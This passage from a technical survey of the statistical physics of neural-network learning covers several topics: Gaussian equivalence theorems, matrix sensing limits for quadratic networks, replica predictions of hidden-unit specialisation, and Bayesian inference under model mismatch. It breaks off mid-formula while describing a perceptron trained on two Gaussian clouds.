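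In regression with the erf activation, the label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, and the equivalent model is linear regression with noise variance $\Delta+\varepsilon$. Dividing the labels by $\rho$ gives unit weights and noise variance $\pi(\Delta+\varepsilon)$. If $\Delta=0.144$, this noise variance equals $\frac12$, as in the earlier regression example, where $q^*=\frac12$ at $\alpha=1$. The rescaling changes the free entropy from $-1.516$ to $-1.516+\frac12\ln\pi\approx-0.943$.

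The best squared error on the network's noise-free output is $\rho^2(1-q^*)+\varepsilon\approx0.174$, compared with 0.333 for always predicting zero. With ten samples per input dimension, it falls to 0.032. More data in the same regime bring it closer to $\varepsilon\approx0.015$ but never below. A student can get below $\varepsilon$ only by learning the nonlinear part, which becomes possible when $n$ is of order $d^2$.

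At $\alpha=1$, the mutual information between the labels and the network's weights is about 0.493 nats per sample. In the linear model, 0.443 nats of this concern the vector $v^*$, and the other 0.050, or $\frac12\ln(1+\varepsilon/\Delta)$, concern the noise $\xi^*_\mu$. These 0.050 nats give the student some information about the nonlinear part on the training inputs, but they do not help to predict a new label.

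With several hidden layers, the coefficients depend on the variance that reaches each layer. Let $\sigma_0=1$ and

$$\sigma_\ell=\mathbb E\,\varphi\big(\sqrt{\sigma_{\ell-1}}\,Z\big)^2,\qquad\rho_\ell=\mathbb E\,\varphi'\big(\sqrt{\sigma_{\ell-1}}\,Z\big),\qquad\varepsilon_\ell=\sigma_\ell-\sigma_{\ell-1}\rho_\ell^2 .$$

The equivalent linear model for $L$ hidden layers has signal coefficient $\eta$ and noise variance $\gamma$, where

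$$\eta=\prod_{\ell=1}^L\rho_\ell,\qquad\gamma=\sum_{j=1}^L\varepsilon_j\prod_{i=j+1}^L\rho_i^2 .$$

For erf, the formulas give:

| Hidden layers | Signal coefficient η | Noise variance γ | Noise as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.0150 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.0089 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.0052 | 5.8% |

The signal shrinks because erf maps its inputs to values between $-1$ and $1$, and no later step restores the lost variance. The lowest relative error in the proportional regime increases only slightly with depth.

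### The conjecture behind the theorem

Cui and colleagues had predicted the same coefficients and the same optimal error in 2023, using the replica method. Their calculation relies on the conjecture that, on a new Gaussian input, the outputs of any fixed number of networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Two different draws should also be correlated only through their linear parts, because the student has learned nothing about the nonlinear part.

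They supported the conjecture with two arguments for a single hidden layer. By the Nishimori identity, the inner weights of a posterior draw have the same Gaussian law as the teacher's, so central limit theorems for random weights apply to a single draw. For the correlation between draws, they assumed that no hidden unit of the student aligns with a hidden unit of the teacher. The results of Aubin and colleagues suggest this because, in narrow networks, such alignment (specialisation) requires $n/d$ to be at least comparable to the number of hidden units, whereas in the proportional regime $n/d$ stays fixed as that number grows. For deeper networks, they gave numerical evidence that the output is Gaussian.

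Camilli and colleagues describe their 2025 theorem as a proof of this conjecture. It proves the conjecture's predictions for the mutual information and optimal error without first showing that the outputs of posterior draws are jointly Gaussian. The theorem assumes independent input entries and a smooth readout, while the conjecture by Cui and colleagues also covers correlated input entries and labels that are the sign of the output. Camilli and colleagues cite an earlier proof of a deep Gaussian equivalence for networks with random, untrained hidden layers.

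### Different datasets and odd activations

The theorem compares two separate learning problems, one in which a student network learns from a teacher network's labels and one in which a linear student learns from a noisy linear teacher's labels. The best possible errors in the two problems have the same limit, but the theorem does not give the error of a linear student trained on the network's labels, or of a student network trained on the linear teacher's. Very different distributions can have the same entropy, so equal entropies do not make the two datasets interchangeable.

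Whether a linear method is good enough for the network's own data is therefore a separate question. The replica prediction of Cui and colleagues that well-tuned ridge regression is optimal addresses it. Ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_\mu\Big(Y_\mu-\frac{w\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

In the equivalent linear model, the best penalty is $\lambda=(\Delta+\varepsilon)/\rho^2$, which is $\frac12$ in the erf example. Using this penalty amounts to treating the nonlinear part as additional label noise. For classification, the predicted errors of ridge and logistic regression are slightly above the optimal error.

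The restriction to odd activations excludes ReLU. If $\mathbb E\varphi(Z)\ne0$, a hidden layer's outputs for different samples share a common component, so they are not nearly orthogonal. Every label then contains the same random offset, $\mathbb E\varphi(Z)\sum_ia_i^*/\sqrt p$. A student can learn this offset from the data, but the linear model above has no such term. Oddness is a stronger condition than is needed to remove the offset. Cui and colleagues expect the equivalence to hold whenever the activation has mean zero at every layer, but the proofs use oddness in several places, including the starting point of the circular path.

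The theorem also assumes that the readout weights are of order one before the division by $\sqrt p$. Bayesian networks with much smaller readout weights can learn features of the data even in the proportional regime, according to *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025).

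## What is proved when the number of samples grows as the square of the dimension?

In this section, $p=\kappa d$ and $n=\alpha d^2$ with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ fixed, so there are $\alpha/\kappa$ samples per first-layer weight. This quadratic regime has enough samples for the student to learn more than the linear part of a wide network. A theorem gives the limiting free entropy for quadratic activations. For other activations, there are replica formulas, many simulations and parts of a proof.

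### A quadratic network depends on one matrix

Take a teacher that squares every pre-activation and averages the results:

$$Y_\mu=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p\Big(\frac{w_k^*\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2=\frac1d\,X_\mu^{\mathsf T}S^*X_\mu,\qquad S^*=\frac1p\,W^{*\mathsf T}W^* .$$

The label is quadratic in the weights but linear in the $d\times d$ matrix $S^*$. For standard Gaussian weights its mean is 1, and it varies between inputs by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$. Subtracting the mean and rescaling gives

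$$\sqrt d\,(Y_\mu-1)\approx\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S^*],\qquad \Phi_\mu=\frac{X_\mu X_\mu^{\mathsf T}-I}{\sqrt d}.$$

The student therefore has to reconstruct a matrix from known linear combinations of its entries. Statisticians call this problem matrix sensing.

The data contain no information about $W^*$ beyond $S^*$. Multiplying $W^*$ by an orthogonal $p\times p$ matrix mixes the hidden units without changing $S^*$, so with Gaussian weights no amount of data is enough to identify the individual units. This symmetry also reduces the number of unknowns. A network with $d=1000$ and $p=500$ has 500,000 weights, but the mixing accounts for $p(p-1)/2=124{,}750$ of them, leaving 375,250.

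### The theorem for matrix sensing

Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, prove the limit for labels $Y_\mu\sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot\mid\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S^*])$. Let $\rho$ be the limit of $\frac1d\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Tr}[S^{*2}]$. Then

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1{d^2}\,\mathbb E\ln Z=\sup_{0\le q\le\rho}\;\inf_{r\ge0}\Big[\psi(r)+\alpha\Psi(q)-\frac{rq}4\Big],$$

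$$\Psi(q)=\mathbb E\ln\int\frac{dw\,e^{-w^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;P_{\rm out}\big(\tilde Y\,\big|\,\sqrt{2q}\,V+\sqrt{2(\rho-q)}\,w\big).$$

This is almost the formula for a one-layer network. The factor $\frac14$ replaces $\frac12$ because a symmetric matrix has only about $d^2/2$ independent entries, and the factors of 2 in $\Psi$ appear because $\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S^*]$ has variance $2\rho$. Xu and colleagues distribute the constants differently between $\psi$ and the other terms. The overlap $Q=\frac1d\mathrm{Tr}[SS^*]$ is a single number, although the number of hidden units grows.

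The theorem has three groups of assumptions:

- The prior is rotationally invariant, so $S^*$ and $OS^*O^{\mathsf T}$ have the same law for every orthogonal matrix $O$. Its density is proportional to $e^{-d\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\omega(S)}$ with a strongly convex function $\omega$, or has a similar form on positive semidefinite matrices of rank $p<d$.
- The sensing matrices have mean zero and the same covariances as a symmetric Gaussian matrix $G_\mu$, whose entries have variance $1/d$ off the diagonal and $2/d$ on it. Moreover, $\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S]$ has nearly the same distribution as $\mathrm{Tr}[G_\mu S]$, uniformly over all $S$ with bounded eigenvalues.
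- The output function is continuous almost everywhere, its values have a bounded moment of some order above two, and the labels contain Gaussian noise.

For the quadratic network, $\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S]$ is a sum of terms $\lambda_i(x_i^2-1)/\sqrt d$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $S$ and the $x_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. By the central limit theorem, this sum is nearly Gaussian if no single eigenvalue dominates.

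### A matrix in noise instead of a single weight

In a one-layer network the weights are independent, so observing each of them in noise gives $d$ separate scalar problems, and $\psi$ is the free entropy of one. The entries of $S^*$ are not independent. They come from a product $W^{*\mathsf T}W^*$, so knowing some of them constrains the others, and estimating them one by one would waste this information. The function $\psi$ is now the free entropy for estimating the whole matrix from $Y'=\sqrt r\,S^*+Z'$, where $Z'$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with the same law as $G_\mu$:

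$$\psi(r)=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1{d^2}\,\mathbb E\ln\int dP_0(S)\,\exp\Big(\frac{d\sqrt r}2\,\mathrm{Tr}[Y'S]-\frac{dr}4\,\mathrm{Tr}[S^2]\Big).$$

This problem remains high-dimensional, but rotational invariance makes it solvable. Let $\mu_r$ be the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of $Y'$. In the convention used here, the result is

$$\psi(r)=\frac{r\rho}4-\frac18-\frac12\iint\ln|x-y|\,\mu_r(dx)\,\mu_r(dy).$$

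The double integral is an entropy. All orientations of $Y'$ are equally likely and its eigenvalues hardly fluctuate, so to leading order the entropy of $Y'$ is the logarithm of the volume of the set of symmetric matrices with those eigenvalues. That volume is proportional to the product of $|\lambda_i-\lambda_j|$ over all pairs $i<j$. There are about $d^2/2$ pairs, which gives the factor $\frac12$.

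The formula can be checked in the case where $S^*$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with the law of $G_\mu$. The eigenvalues of $Y'$ then follow a semicircle law of variance $1+r$, and the formula gives $\psi(r)=\frac14(r-\ln(1+r))$. This is half the function for a single Gaussian weight, as it should be, since $S^*$ has about $d^2/2$ independent entries.

The derivative of $\psi$ gives the smallest possible squared error on $S^*$, divided by $d$. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier and colleagues use it in the form

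$$\mathrm{mmse}(r)=\frac1r\Big(1-\frac{4\pi^2}3\int\mu_r(x)^3\,dx\Big).$$

The optimum satisfies $q=\rho-\mathrm{mmse}(r)$ and $r=4\alpha\Psi'(q)$, so computing the optimal error requires only the eigenvalue density $\mu_r$.

We can use this to see how many samples determine the matrix when the noise is very weak. Suppose $\kappa<1$, so that $S^*$ has rank $p$. For large $r$, a share $1-\kappa$ of the eigenvalues of $Y'$ comes from noise alone and forms a semicircle of variance $1-\kappa$. The others spread out and contribute almost nothing to the integral. Hence $\mathrm{mmse}(r)\approx(2\kappa-\kappa^2)/r$. As the label noise tends to zero, the potential near $q=\rho$, after minimising over $r$, behaves like

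$$\frac12\Big(\kappa-\frac{\kappa^2}2-\alpha\Big)\ln(\rho-q).$$

It diverges to $+\infty$ once $\alpha>\kappa-\kappa^2/2$, and the optimal error then vanishes. For $\kappa=\frac12$ the threshold is $\alpha=0.375$, or 375,000 samples at $d=1000$. This matches the number of unknowns counted above.

### How the proof works

Xu and colleagues begin by replacing the sensing matrices with Gaussian ones. For $t$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, they use the path

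$$U_\mu(t)=\Phi_\mu\cos t+G_\mu\sin t ,$$

which keeps the covariances fixed. The derivative of the free entropy contains the velocity $-\Phi_\mu\sin t+G_\mu\cos t$. If $\Phi_\mu$ were Gaussian, the velocity would be independent of $U_\mu(t)$ and its contribution would average to zero. To use this for other matrices, the proof isolates one sample at a time. The posterior based on the remaining samples does not depend on $\Phi_\mu$, and the assumption about $\mathrm{Tr}[\Phi_\mu S]$ lets a Gaussian matrix take its place. There are $\alpha d^2$ samples and the free entropy has a factor $1/d^2$, so it is enough that the error from each sample tends to zero.

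The remaining problem is a generalised linear model with Gaussian data and an unusual prior, to which adaptive interpolation applies. The path is the same as in the one-layer proof, with $\mathrm{Tr}[G_\mu S^*]$ as the pre-activation and $\sqrt{R_1(t)}\,S^*+Z'$ as the direct observation. The strengths $R_1$ and $R_2$ are both scalars, so the volume condition that remains unproved for committee machines causes no difficulty. The same choices of $q(t)$ and $r(t)$ as in the one-layer proof give the matching bounds.

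The new difficulty is the concentration of the free entropy. The one-layer proof changes one weight at a time, which is impossible when the entries of $S^*$ depend on one another. Xu and colleagues write $S^*=O\Lambda O^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Lambda$ contains the eigenvalues. The rotation $O$ can be absorbed into the data, because Gaussian sensing matrices and Gaussian noise look the same after a rotation. For the eigenvalues, they use a Poincaré inequality,

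$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\Lambda)\big)\le\frac{C}{d}\;\mathbb E\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_i}\Big)^2 ,$$

which follows from the convexity of $\omega$. Together these steps bound the variance of $\frac1{d^2}\ln Z$ by a constant times $1/d^2$.

At $t=1$ the entries of $S^*$ are still coupled, although the labels no longer are. The path ends at the problem of estimating a matrix in noise, whose limit was already known.

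### Back to the network

For the network itself, Xu and colleagues add noise of variance $\Delta$ inside each hidden unit and further noise to the label:

$$Y_\mu=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^p\Big(\frac{w_k^*\cdot X_\mu}{\sqrt d}+\sqrt\Delta\,z_{\mu k}\Big)^2+\sqrt{\frac{\Delta_0}d}\;\zeta_\mu .$$

(Their definition omits the factor $1/\sqrt d$ in the last term, but their proof uses it. Without this factor, the noise would dominate the signal.) Another interpolation shows that the noise inside the units acts like Gaussian noise on the rescaled label. The total noise variance is $2\Delta(2+\Delta)/\kappa+\Delta_0$. The proof requires $\Delta_0>0$, but they believe this condition is unnecessary.

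After subtracting the part due to noise and rescaling, the best test error tends to $\kappa(\rho-q^*)$. For Gaussian weights, $\rho=1+1/\kappa$. Without data, the student's estimate is $S=I$, which has overlap 1 with $S^*$, so the error is $\kappa(\rho-1)=1$.

The theorem leaves out $\kappa=1$, where the network has as many hidden units as inputs. For $\kappa>1$ the function $\omega$ is

$$\omega(x)=\frac\kappa2x-\frac{\kappa-1}2\ln x .$$

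At $\kappa=1$ the logarithm disappears and $\omega$ becomes a straight line, so the Poincaré inequality no longer follows from convexity. For $\kappa<1$ the zero eigenvalues contribute an extra convex term. Xu and colleagues expect the exclusion to be an artefact of the proof. One reason to agree is that the ordinary Poincaré inequality for the Gaussian matrix $W^*$ gives a similar bound at every $\kappa$,

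$$\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\Lambda)\big)\le\frac4p\;\mathbb E\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda_i}\Big)^2 .$$

It is not an immediate repair, because the proof also truncates the eigenvalues, and after truncation $W^*$ is no longer Gaussian.

Apart from this case, the theorem settles the conjecture of Maillard and colleagues (2024) on the optimal error of quadratic networks. They had suggested a proof based on message passing. A version for rectangular matrices confirms a similar prediction for bilinear sequence regression, a model of learning from long sequences of tokens. Cui and colleagues had suggested that on the order of $d^2$ samples suffice to learn functions given by two-layer networks with about $d^2$ parameters, and the theorem answers part of their question by proving this for quadratic polynomials.

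### A replica formula for other activations

Other activations have more than a quadratic part. Let the output be $\frac1{\sqrt p}\sum_ia_i\varphi(h_i)$, with pre-activations $h_i$, readout weights $a_i$ of mean square 1, and an activation with mean zero. As before, let $c_k=\mathbb E[\varphi(z)\mathrm{He}_k(z)]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number. To predict how well a posterior draw does on a new input, we need the covariance between its output and the teacher's. Write $\Omega_{ij}=w_i^*\cdot w_j/d$ for the overlap between unit $i$ of the teacher and unit $j$ of the draw. The covariance is

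$$K=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{c_k^2}{k!}\;\frac1p\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,\Omega_{ij}^k .$$

With $d^2$ samples the student learns the linear part perfectly, so the $k=1$ term equals $c_1^2$. For the other terms, suppose each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit, and number the units so that aligned pairs have $i=j$. The overlaps with $i\ne j$, of which there are about $p^2$, are then of order $1/\sqrt d$. Together they can contribute order $p/d=\kappa$ for $k=2$, but for $k=3$ they contribute at most order $p\,d^{-3/2}$, which vanishes. So only the quadratic part retains a matrix structure, and the higher terms depend just on the overlaps $\Omega_{ii}$.

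If $c_2=0$, as for every odd activation, the prediction of Barbier and colleagues simplifies greatly. For equal readout weights, the limit of $\frac1{d^2}\mathbb E\ln Z$ is the largest stationary value of

$$\alpha\Psi+\kappa\Big[\psi(r)-\frac{rq}2\Big].$$

Here $\psi$ is again the function for a single weight, and $\Psi$ depends on $q$ through $K=c_1^2+g(q)$, where $g(q)=\sum_{k\ge3}c_k^2q^k/k!$. If the readout weights are unequal, $q$ and $r$ become functions of $a$, and the bracket is averaged over $a$.

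The activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ gives an example that we can work out by hand. Here $c_0=c_1=c_2=0$ and $g(q)=q^3$. With Gaussian weights and label noise of variance $\Delta$, minimising over $r$ and dividing by $\kappa$ leaves

$$\frac12\big[q+\ln(1-q)\big]-\frac{\alpha}{2\kappa}\ln\big(2\pi e(\Delta+1-q^3)\big).$$

At $\Delta=0.1$, the maximum stays at $q=0$ until $\alpha/\kappa\approx1.28$, where it jumps to $q\approx0.86$ and the test error on the noise-free output falls from 1 to about 0.37. For $d=1000$ and $p=500$, this means the student learns nothing useful before about 640,000 samples and then identifies all the hidden units at once. This kind of specialisation cannot happen in a quadratic network with Gaussian weights.

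When $c_2\ne0$, the potential also contains the free entropy of a matrix observed in noise. The student first learns the quadratic part of the teacher, as in matrix sensing, while the higher terms act as noise. Hidden units specialise later, starting with those that have large readout weights. To combine the two effects, Barbier and colleagues replace the true law of the matrix $\sum_ia_iw_iw_i^{\mathsf T}$, given the overlaps, with a simpler law that has the same second moment.

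This replacement may be only approximate, and it can be tested against the theorem of Xu and colleagues. For quadratic activations and Gaussian weights, the correct solution has no specialisation at any $\kappa$. The replica equations, when solved numerically, agree with this for $\kappa$ above about 1 but seem to select a specialised solution below it. The resulting free entropy differs from the correct one by at most about 1%. Barbier and colleagues cannot rule out numerical error as the cause, because their potential is very flat in $q$ and the matrix integrals are hard to evaluate.

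Whether the student knows the readout weights makes no difference to any of these limits, and for this there is a short proof. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I\big((W^*,a^*);\text{data}\big)=I\big(W^*;\text{data}\mid a^*\big)+I\big(a^*;\text{data}\big).$$

For discrete readout weights, the last term is at most the entropy of $p$ numbers, which is negligible compared with $d^2$.

### Testing the Gaussian hypothesis

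The replica formula rests on the hypothesis that the teacher and any fixed number of posterior draws, evaluated on the same new input, have jointly Gaussian outputs in the limit, with a covariance $K$ that does not depend on the dataset. This resembles the conjecture of Cui and colleagues for $n$ proportional to $d$, except that $K$ now includes nonlinear terms.

Barbier and colleagues tested this for a ReLU network with its mean subtracted, at $d=300$, $\kappa=\frac12$, $\alpha=3$ and $\Delta=0.1$. They drew weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method. The teacher's outputs had the predicted Gaussian distribution, and so did the part of the student's output uncorrelated with the teacher's. The joint moment generating function $\mathbb E\,e^{t_0\lambda^0+t_1\lambda}$ of the two outputs, for $t_0$ and $t_1$ between 0 and 1, differed from the prediction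 by 1.5% on average. Because $t_0$ and $t_1$ are small, this comparison mainly checks the low-order moments, but those matter most for the squared error.

They also compared predicted and measured test errors. At $d=200$, sampling runs that started at the teacher's weights had test errors close to those of the specialised solution for ReLU and $\tanh(2x)$. The errors of a message-passing algorithm that learns only the linear and quadratic parts matched the unspecialised solution. These runs confirm that both solutions describe real states of the network. But a run that starts at the teacher may stay near it even when the unspecialised state has more posterior weight, so such a run does not by itself locate the transition.

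Specialisation can be hard to reach in runs that start from random weights. When the readout weights take only a few values, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo quickly reaches the error of the unspecialised solution and then stalls for a time that appears to grow exponentially with $d$. For ReLU with equal readout weights, $\kappa=\frac12$, $\alpha=5$ and $\Delta=10^{-4}$, the unspecialised error is 0.012 and the optimal error is about 0.00001, with $\alpha$ far above the predicted transition at 0.22. The time that the optimiser Adam needs to beat the unspecialised error also fits an exponential better than a power law. With Gaussian readout weights, the fits do not distinguish between exponential and power-law growth.

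### What a proof for general activations still needs

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for two-layer networks whenever $c_2=0$, and give a partial proof for a special case. The simplest candidates for a full proof are activations with $c_0=c_1=c_2=0$, such as $\mathrm{He}_3$, because the formula then involves neither a linear part nor a matrix integral. Even for these activations, the replica derivation rests on several assumptions that a proof would have to justify.

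One unproved step is the Gaussian hypothesis. For the teacher alone, it is a central limit theorem for $p$ independent hidden units. The student's hidden units depend on one another through the data, so a proof would have to control their correlations.

Another is that different units of teacher and student have overlaps of order $1/\sqrt d$. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* proves this on average for equal readout weights, using the symmetry among the hidden units. In the simple case where each network's weight vectors are orthonormal, the squared overlaps of one teacher unit with all $p$ student units add up to at most 1. Exchanging student units does not change the posterior, so all these overlaps have the same average square, which is at most $1/p$. But the argument applies equally to a unit and its own counterpart,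 so it cannot show that the student specialises. To see specialisation, one must first fix the numbering of the units, for example with a little side information. There are only $p!$ numberings, and $\ln p!$ is of order $d\ln d$, so fixing the numbering does not affect the free entropy at order $d^2$. Unequal readout weights break the symmetry, and the paper states that a proof for that case would need new ideas.

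Finally, the overlaps of matching units must concentrate, which the theorem used for committee machines guarantees only at fixed $p$.

### Learning hidden units one at a time

The same 2026 paper derives a formula for unequal readout weights without replicas. Let $b_i=a_i/\sqrt p$, normalised so that $\sum_ib_i^2=1$, and assume $c_2=0$. The derivation isolates one hidden unit and treats the student's uncertainty about all the others as Gaussian noise. What remains is a one-layer network with label noise of variance $(\Delta+\epsilon)/b_i^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the test error of the whole network. This leads to the equations

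$$q_i=m\Big(\frac{n\,b_i^2}{d\,(\Delta+\epsilon)}\Big),\qquad \epsilon=\sum_ib_i^2\big(g(1)-g(q_i)\big),$$

where $m(\lambda)$ is the value of $q$ that maximises $\lambda g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)$. This function is zero up to a threshold and then jumps. For $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ the threshold is about 1.46, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65. As the dataset grows, the hidden units cross the threshold in order of their readout weights, and the test error falls in steps.

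The equations can have more than one solution. In the earlier example with equal readout weights and $\Delta=0.1$, they have both a $q=0$ solution and a specialised one when $\alpha/\kappa$ is between about 1.20 and 1.60. The free entropy is needed to determine that the transition occurs at 1.28.

If $b_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$, unit $i$ becomes learnable when $n\,i^{-2\beta}/d$ exceeds a constant, so the number of learnable units grows like $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$. Each learned unit adds an error of order $d/n$, and each unlearned one adds an error of order $b_i^2$. With $n$ proportional to $d^2$ and $p$ proportional to $d$, this gives the following orders of magnitude:

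| Readout weights | Best test error | Learnable hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All of similar size | constant | $d$ |
| $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta<\frac12$ | constant | $d$ |
| $i^{-1/2}$ | $\ln\ln d/\ln d$ | $d/\ln d$ |
| $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$ | $d^{1/(2\beta)-1}$ | $d^{1/(2\beta)}$ |
| Exponentially decaying | $\ln d/d$ | $\ln d$ |
| Only a few nonzero | $1/d$ | constant |

Simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units match the predicted errors and overlaps. They do not test the predicted number of learnable units, because each run started with those units already set to the teacher's weights and the other units random. Students trained with Adam provide a less direct check. Those with about as many hidden units as the predicted number of learnable units did better than students with the teacher's full width, and their errors followed the predicted power laws until, at large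 $n$, about 5% of the weakest units remained unlearned.

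## Does the method still work when the student's model is wrong?

The method can still work, but it needs a replacement for the Nishimori identity, which holds only if the student's prior and noise law are correct. For one-layer networks with a convex loss, the replacement is log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of the posterior density is a concave function of the weights. Two-layer networks generally lack this property.

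### A student with the wrong noise level

We return to linear regression with standard Gaussian weights and $n=d$. The student assumes a noise variance of $\frac12$, but the true variance is $\Delta_*$. *Performance of Bayesian linear regression in a model with mismatch* (Barbier, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the limiting squared error per weight for such mismatches. Its formula gives $(1+\Delta_*)/3$ here.

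The student's posterior gives an expected error of $\frac12$ for every $\Delta_*$, because the posterior covariance depends on the inputs and the assumed noise but not on the labels. If $\Delta_*=2$, the actual error is 1, no better than estimating every weight as zero. Using the true variance would reduce it to 0.73. If $\Delta_*=0.1$, the actual error is about 0.37, so the expected error is too high.

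The average squared error of the posterior mean is $1-2Q+R$, where $Q$ is the overlap with the teacher and $R$ is the overlap between replicas. In this example, $Q=\frac12$ for every $\Delta_*$, while $R=(1+\Delta_*)/3$, so $Q=R$ only if the student's variance is correct.

An interpolating path therefore needs separate parameters, $m$ for $Q$ and $q$ for $R$. In rank-one matrix estimation with entries $\pm1$, for example, the noise contributes a negative term involving $R$ to the remainder, and the signal contributes a positive term involving $Q$. If the student assumes the wrong signal strength, we can no longer use the Nishimori identity to combine the two terms, so the remainder can have either sign.

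Replica symmetry can also break, in which case no single $q$ describes the overlaps between replicas. *An inference problem in a mismatched setting* (2021) uses an adaptive path for the overlap with the hidden vector alone. The derivative of the mean overlap with respect to the added field is proportional to a posterior variance. It is therefore nonnegative without any Nishimori identity, and the path cannot compress its starting values. What remains is a spin glass in an external field, whose free entropy involves the Parisi functional. (*Parisi formula and large deviations for mean-field spin glasses with Mattis interactions* (2026) is a later work on models with this kind of signal.)

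### What log-concavity provides

If the log-likelihood and the logarithm of the prior density are both concave in the weights, the posterior is log-concave and so cannot have two separate peaks. Two inequalities make log-concavity useful in proofs.

The Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds the variance of a smooth function under a log-concave density. If minus the log-density has curvature at least $\kappa$ in every direction, the variance is at most $1/\kappa$ times the mean squared length of the function's gradient. The overlap $w\cdot w'/d$ between two replicas has a gradient of squared length $(\|w\|^2+\|w'\|^2)/d^2$, which is of order $1/d$, so the variance of the overlap for a given dataset is at most of order $1/(\kappa d)$.

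To bound how much the posterior mean of the overlap varies between datasets, the proof adds a small coupling $a\,w\cdot w'$ to the exponent for a pair of replicas. The derivative of the pair's free entropy at $a=0$ is this posterior mean. The free entropy has variance of order $1/d$, and the Brascamp–Lieb inequality bounds its second derivative in $a$. By convexity, the squared fluctuations of the first derivative are then at most a constant times $a^2+1/(da^2)$, and choosing $a=d^{-1/4}$ gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt d$.

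The curvature is bounded everywhere, so the proof does not need an average over a small extra observation or the volume condition that is still unproved for committee machines.

The Prékopa–Leindler inequality implies that integrating a log-concave function over some of its variables leaves a log-concave function of the others. A partition function is an integral over the weights, so its logarithm is concave in any parameter for which the exponent is jointly concave in that parameter and the weights. This concavity can give inequalities with a definite sign where the Nishimori identity no longer does.

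### Linear regression with a wrong prior and noise law

Barbier and colleagues allow any true weight vector $w^*$ for which $\|w^*\|^2/d$ converges. The labels contain Gaussian noise, but the student may assume a different noise law, with density proportional to $e^{u}$ for a smooth concave $u$ that falls at most quadratically. The student uses a Gaussian prior regardless of how $w^*$ was generated.

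The analysis uses the difference $w-w^*$ instead of $w$. Rotating Gaussian inputs does not change their distribution, so only the length of $w^*$ matters. With these two simplifications, the regression problem becomes a version of the Shcherbina–Tirozzi model, a spin glass with continuous spins. The squared error of the posterior mean becomes an overlap between two replicas of this model.

The proof then uses the cavity method, which removes one weight or one sample and calculates how the rest of the system responds. This gives four equations in four unknowns, and if they have a unique solution, the theorem gives the limits of the free entropy and the squared error. For a squared loss, Barbier and colleagues solve the equations explicitly and show that the solution is unique, so the result for a student with the wrong noise variance doesn't require assuming uniqueness.

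They also find that raising the whole posterior density to a power $\beta$ leaves the error unchanged for this loss. This is exact for every dataset because the posterior is Gaussian, so $\beta$ only rescales its covariance, and its mean is always the ridge regression solution. They call the result surprising and attribute it to the isotropy of the inputs, but it does not require isotropy.

### A perceptron trained on two Gaussian clouds

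Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, bring adaptive interpolation to a mismatched classifier. Each label $y_\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$X_\mu=\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\,y_\mu\,\theta+Z_\mu ,$$

where $Z_\mu$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\theta$ has independent random entries of mean square 1. The inputs form two overlapping clouds, centred at $\pm\lambda\theta/\sqrt d$. The student draws weights with density proportional to $e^{-\beta H(w)}$, where

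$$-H(w)=\sum_\mu u_{y_\mu}\Big(\frac{X_\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt d}\Big)-\sum_i\phi(w_i)-\frac\kappa2\|w\|^2 .$$

The function $u_y$ is minus a convex loss, such as the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, and $\phi$ is a convex penalty. Both must be smooth, with bounded second derivatives, and $\kappa$ must be positive. As $\beta\to\infty$, the draws approach the minimiser of the penalised loss.

The logistic loss matches the true probability of a label given its input when $w=2\lambda\theta$. The student's posterior is still wrong because the perceptron doesn't use the information about $\theta$ in the inputs, and because the prior need not match $\theta$.

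The path uses six functions of $t$:

| Function | Role |
|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Mean squared weight, $\Vert w\Vert^2/d$ |
| $q$ | Overlap between two replicas, $w\cdot w'/d$ |
| $m$ | Overlap with the centre, $\theta\cdot w/d$ |
| $r$ | Variance of a random field on each weight |
| $\delta$ | Extra quadratic penalty on each weight |
| $h$ | Strength of a field in the direction of $\theta$ |

Write a bar for the integral from 0 to $t$, for example $\bar r=\int_0^t r(v)\,dv$. The interpolating Hamiltonian is

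$$-H_t(w,\xi)=\sum_\mu u_{y_\mu}(s_\mu)+\sqrt{\bar r}\,z\cdot w+\lambda\bar h\,\theta\cdot w-\sum_i\phi(w_i)-\frac{\kappa+\bar\delta}2\|w\|^2 ,$$

$$s_\mu=\sqrt{\frac{1-t}d}\,Z_\mu\cdot w+(1-t)\lambda y_\mu\frac{\theta\cdot w}d+\lambda y_\mu\bar m+\sqrt{\bar q}\,v_\mu+\sqrt{\bar\rho-\bar q}\,\xi_\mu .$$

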